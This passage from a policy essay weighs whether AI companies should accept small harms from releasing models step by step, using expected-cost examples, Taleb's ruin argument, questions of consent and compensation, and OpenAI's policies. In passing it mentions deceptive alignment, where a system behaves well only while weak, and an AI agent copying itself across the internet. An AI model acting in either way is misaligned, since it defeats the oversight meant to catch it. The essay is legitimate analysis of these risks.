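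Other writers favour resilience without arguing that anyone should accept harm to get it. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor urge governments to prepare now for developments they cannot predict. In a follow-up essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), they suggest measures that do not require an incident to happen first, such as screening synthetic biology orders and using AI to test the computer security of schools, hospitals and power grids.

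*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), by Jamie Bernardi and colleagues, similarly examines ways to reduce the damage from AI capabilities that have already spread. People can avoid a harmful use, defend against it or remedy its effects. If a bank starts checking large payments by phone because its staff have read about voice cloning, it has adapted without losing any money. One can therefore agree with all these writers about resilience and still think society should prevent every small AI incident it can.

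### What the argument assumes

To get from "societies need resilience" to "societies should accept small AI harms", one needs five premises:

1. Small harms come before large ones.
2. They resemble the large ones closely enough to teach people something useful.
3. Institutions learn the lesson in time.
4. Institutions could not learn it more cheaply.
5. The exposure does not itself make a large harm more likely.

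OpenAI expects small harms to come first because AI models have steadily become more useful. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, objects that progress has already included several sudden changes, and that existing precautions may stop working at a future one, just as failures become more dangerous.

Even steady progress in AI can lead to a sudden increase in harm. Suppose a cyberattack has ten steps, all of which an AI model must complete. A model that succeeds at each step half the time completes about one attack in 1,000. If its success rate per step rises to 80%, it completes 11% of attacks, and at 95% it completes 60%. Anyone who counted only completed attacks would have had little warning. Testers who measured each step separately would see the danger coming, but they would learn of it from the tests, without any small harm having to occur.

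Narayanan and Kapoor offer the best reason to think that small failures resemble large ones. They argue that an AI system has to prove reliable at less important decisions before an organisation lets it make important ones. A robot told to fetch paperclips as fast as possible might ignore traffic laws or steal the paperclips, but its owners would then shut it down and redesign it, so it would never get to run a factory.

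This reasoning fails if a system behaves well only while it has little power, which researchers call deceptive alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor regard it as an engineering problem, and point out that developers can examine a model's internals and use other AI systems to detect deception. OpenAI itself describes lessons from earlier models as "useful but not definitive" for later ones. Small harms probably resemble larger ones closely when the larger harm is the same kind on a bigger scale, such as more widespread fraud, but much less when the larger harm comes from a capability that earlier models lacked.

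Whether institutions learn in time depends on how fast AI spreads. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2025 that organisations were adopting it slowly for consequential tasks, which would leave regulators time to act. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes that advanced AI will be slow to spread. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that attackers don't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI, and that the US government's investment in resilience has been underwhelming. To do better, the government would have to pass laws, provide money, coordinate its agencies and warn people quickly.

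They reply that defenders have caught up before. In the early years of the internet, 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites and search engines. Companies responded with better browsers, automated testing, faster patching and rewards for people who reported flaws. They could take years to do this because the damage was recoverable.

Wildavsky doubted that people could learn the lessons with less harm. His letter quotes the economist Herbert Simon, who called the world the largest laboratory and thought research was often a less reliable guide than experience. The philosopher Moti Mizrahi disagrees in *Don't let tech companies use us as guinea pigs* (The Hill, 2023). He argues that AI companies should have to test their products on informed volunteers before selling them, as drug companies do with new drugs.

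Medicine also partly supports Wildavsky. If a side effect strikes one patient in 10,000, a trial with 3,000 patients has only about a 26% chance of including even one case. A million patients would include about 100 cases, so researchers keep studying a drug after it goes on sale. But the trials have already caught the common side effects, so wide use has to reveal only what they missed. OpenAI mentions several similar steps it could take with a risky model, including testing it in a secure setting, limiting it to trusted users, or releasing something the model has made instead of the model itself.

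The release of ChatGPT illustrates how exposure might raise the larger risk. Mowshowitz argues that it mainly set off a surge of spending on AI and brought OpenAI money and attention. If so, people got early experience with a weak chatbot but less time to prepare for its stronger successors. OpenAI's 2023 statement lists "accelerating an unsafe race" among the possible downsides of deployment. Small incidents that end well can also make people complacent, as the research on near misses found.

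A company can answer that its rivals would have released something similar anyway. Narayanan and Kapoor add that wide access gives defenders better tools and prevents a few companies from holding all the power. But they admit that wide access suits only one view of the future. Making powerful AI widely available would help against fraud and monopoly, but it could also help unleash uncontrollable superintelligence, if that is the real danger.

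### A break-even calculation

Suppose ten small incidents each cause a loss of 1 unit and might help prevent a large loss of 1,000 units. Without the incidents, the chance of the large loss is 5%.

| | Cost of small incidents | Chance of the large loss | Expected total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No small incidents | 0 | 5% | 50 |
| Incidents, and people learn from them | 10 | 3% | 40 |
| Incidents, and complacency or wider deployment raises the risk | 10 | 6% | 70 |

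If people learn enough to cut the chance from 5% to 3%, the incidents reduce total expected harm by 10 units. If people become complacent, or wider deployment creates new dangers, and the chance rises to 6%, the incidents increase it by 20 units. At 4%, total expected harm stays the same.

Someone unsure whether the chance would fall to 3% or rise to 6% should accept the incidents only if a fall is at least twice as likely as a rise. A cheaper way of learning can be better even if it teaches less. For example, a testing programme that cost 2 units and cut the chance only to 3.5% would bring the total to 37, below 40.

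Nobody knows the real figures for AI, and researchers will not be able to learn them from experience. To reliably detect a fall from 5% to 3% in the chance of a large loss, they would need to compare about 1,500 societies that had small incidents with 1,500 that did not. People who use the argument therefore have to rely on judgement for the most important question, whether small incidents make a large loss more or less likely.

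### When the large loss is ruin

The calculation assumes that society can absorb a loss of 1,000. *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (Taleb, Read et al., 2014) argues that this reasoning fails if the loss is ruin. A gambler who has lost everything cannot win it back, because he has nothing left to bet.

The paper divides harms by whether they can spread. If a harm stays local, people can weigh it against the benefits in the usual way. If it could spread through a whole society and never be undone, the paper requires whoever proposes the action to show with near certainty that it is safe, even if nobody has shown that it is dangerous.

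Small chances of ruin add up when people take them repeatedly. With a 1% chance of ruin in each round, the chance of surviving 100 rounds is about 37% (0.99^100). The paper's example is a risk of one in ten thousand, which leaves about the same chance of survival after 10,000 rounds. A company that releases a new model every few months could reasonably call the risk of each release small and still run a large risk over time.

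Defenders of iterative deployment can reasonably reply that the risk need not stay the same. If it started at 1% and people learned enough to halve it after every round, the total risk would stay below 2% over any number of rounds. But the lessons would have to come from incidents that society survived, and people would have to learn faster than the models became more dangerous. Taleb and colleagues observe that people usually prepare for a disaster only after one has happened. That works tolerably well for floods, but not for ruin, which would leave nobody to prepare.

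Taleb's theory therefore supports accepting small harms only when they stay local, as when one restaurant closes or one aircraft crashes. A chatbot that misquotes a shop's refund policy does local harm, but an AI agent that copied itself across the internet would not, even if the first copies did very little damage. By his reasoning, one should consider how far a harm could spread before considering its current size.

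The paper treats the harm from ruin as infinite, so no benefit can outweigh even a tiny chance of it. Yet withholding a technology may also carry a tiny chance of ruin, for instance if AI could have helped stop a deadly engineered virus. Thierer argues in his 2023 study that sweeping restrictions on AI could create existential risks of their own. If both options have infinite expected harm, expected harm can't be used to choose between them. One can avoid this problem by comparing the chances of ruin directly and preferring the option with the lower chance.

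Thierer and Taleb would both restrict a technology that threatened irreversible catastrophe, but they disagree about who has the burden of proof. Thierer expects critics of an AI system to demonstrate its risk and account for the benefits lost by restricting it, while Taleb and colleagues expect its developers to demonstrate that it is safe. Neither critics nor developers can produce a convincing estimate for future AI systems, so whichever side has the burden of proof loses.

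### Who takes the risk and who pays

Moral hazard occurs when people take more risk because someone else will bear the loss. Suppose a company earns 15 units by releasing a model early and bears a tenth of any harm. If the release causes 20 units of harm, as in the bad case above, the company bears 2 and still gains 13. Everyone else loses 18, so the company and the public together are 5 units worse off.

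*Radical Optionality*, a work on AI policy, argues that markets handle such cases badly. Competition pushes companies to move quickly and spend too little on safety, and the gravest harms, such as damage to national security or democracy, fall mostly on outsiders. Short criticised Wildavsky on similar grounds. Trial and error makes society safer only if companies want to find and correct their errors, and he wrote that research had seldom supported the assumption that they do. He thought that governments, unions and scientists also cut corners when it suited them.

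The argument also faces a problem of consent. Mizrahi objects that patients in a drug trial have volunteered, whereas AI companies test their products on everyone. Some of the people harmed, such as the victims of a voice-cloning scam, may never have used an AI product.

Wildavsky answered part of this objection in 1979 by arguing that every policy, including caution, makes somebody bear a risk. Blocking nuclear power, for example, would make energy more expensive, which hurts poor people most. But he focused mainly on total benefits and harms, and Short faults him for giving too little weight to how they are shared. People who gain nothing from an experiment can reasonably object to it even if its total benefits exceed its total harms.

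A company that profits from exposing society to small AI harms has a motive to believe that this exposure makes society safer. The argument can then become a rationalisation for what the company wanted to do anyway. It may still be true, since a drug company can profit from a medicine that works. But a company with this motive should not be the only judge of whether the chance of a large loss is falling to 3% or rising to 6%.

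### Telling an experiment from an excuse

Outsiders cannot see a company's motives, but they can see whether it has accepted constraints that would make no sense if it only wanted an excuse. Four are especially informative:

- The company sets limits before the release on who may use the system, for what, and how much harm to outsiders it will tolerate.
- It states in advance what would make it stop, and keeps the ability to stop.
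- It lets independent investigators find out what went wrong and publish their findings.
- It compensates people who are harmed.

Whether a company can withdraw a model depends partly on how it releases it. A company can switch off a model that people reach only through its own servers, but once it publishes the weights, the numbers that make the model work, anyone may have a copy. Mowshowitz therefore thinks a closed release can responsibly be much bolder than an open one. He defends OpenAI's initial refusal to publish the full GPT-2. Nobody knew then what people would do with the model, and a staged release let OpenAI find out while it could still withhold the full version.

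OpenAI's policy meets some of these conditions:

| Condition | What OpenAI has said or done | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Limits set beforehand | It tests models for dangerous capabilities and sets criteria for releasing them | A stated limit on harm to outsiders |
| A stopping rule | It said in 2023 that it would change its plans if the downsides of deployment came to outweigh the upsides, and in 2026 that it expects to need to solve serious problems with others before proceeding | A measurable result that would trigger a stop |
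| Independent investigation | It called for independent audits before release in 2023, and asked METR and Redwood Research to investigate the breach of Hugging Face | Investigators who choose their own scope, since OpenAI limited them to one week in July |
| Compensation | None of its three statements on iterative deployment promises any | A way for people outside the company to recover their losses |

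Iterative deployment is therefore more than an excuse. A company that wanted only an excuse would hardly have let outsiders publish a long report on the breach. After the breach, OpenAI also adopted a rule for pausing internal tests when a severe alert goes off. But it has no comparable public rule for releases, and Mowshowitz considers such a rule the essential part. He thinks releasing models step by step is a good policy only if the company also uses it to judge when to stop.

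Compensation is the condition that would most change a company's incentives. If the company in the example had to pay for all 20 units of harm, it would lose 5 by releasing the model and would have reason to wait. Thierer would leave compensation to the courts. Short doubted that lawsuits deterred companies from causing injuries that take years to appear, or that they paid victims in proportion to the harm. Victims of AI fraud may also be unable to establish which company's model the criminal used.

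If every large developer contributed to a shared fund, it could pay victims of AI harms without anyone having to identify the model responsible. Martin Katzman, in a review of *Searching for Safety*, argues that people find a widely beneficial technology least acceptable when its losses fall on an unlucky few, and that spreading those losses is itself a form of resilience. However, paying people afterwards does not replace their consent, and no fund could compensate anyone for ruin.

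### What withholding costs

Supporters of early release answer that caution also harms people, although its victims are harder to identify. Wildavsky argued that existing dangers keep doing damage while people wait for a guarantee that something new is safe. For example, if an AI system could catch dangerous drug combinations, a hospital that waited a year for more evidence would keep making errors the system might have prevented.

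Restrictions can also weaken defenders. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that programs that find software flaws automatically have outperformed people for years and that anyone can download them. Attackers could use them, but defenders gained more because they knew their own systems better and could fix the flaws they found. In the 1990s, the US government tried to restrict encryption because criminals might use it. It later dropped most of those restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

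They also doubt that governments could keep powerful AI from spreading for long. Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain, but AI has no equivalent. They estimate that models anyone can download are only months behind the best closed ones. To delay the spread further, governments would have to control what researchers publish and which models companies release. If a breakthrough then made powerful models cheap, a society that had relied on those controls would be badly prepared. They accept that a short delay can be useful if defenders spend it preparing.

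The benefits of a release can change the result of the earlier calculation. If the system also does 25 units of good, releasing it is better than withholding it even if the chance of the large loss rises to 6%, because the net harm is 70 − 25, or 45, compared with 50 if it is withheld. But the release is worthwhile because the product is useful, not because people learn from its failures. The ten incidents are still harmful, and the company should still prevent as many as it can at low cost. This calculation applies only to losses that society can recover from.

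There are also many options between releasing a system to everyone and withholding it. Ten hospitals could try the system that checks drug combinations, with pharmacists reviewing its advice, while ten similar hospitals carried on as before. Patients elsewhere would wait longer for any benefit, but doctors would learn whether the system prevents more errors than it causes, and pharmacists could catch most of its mistakes before they reached a patient.
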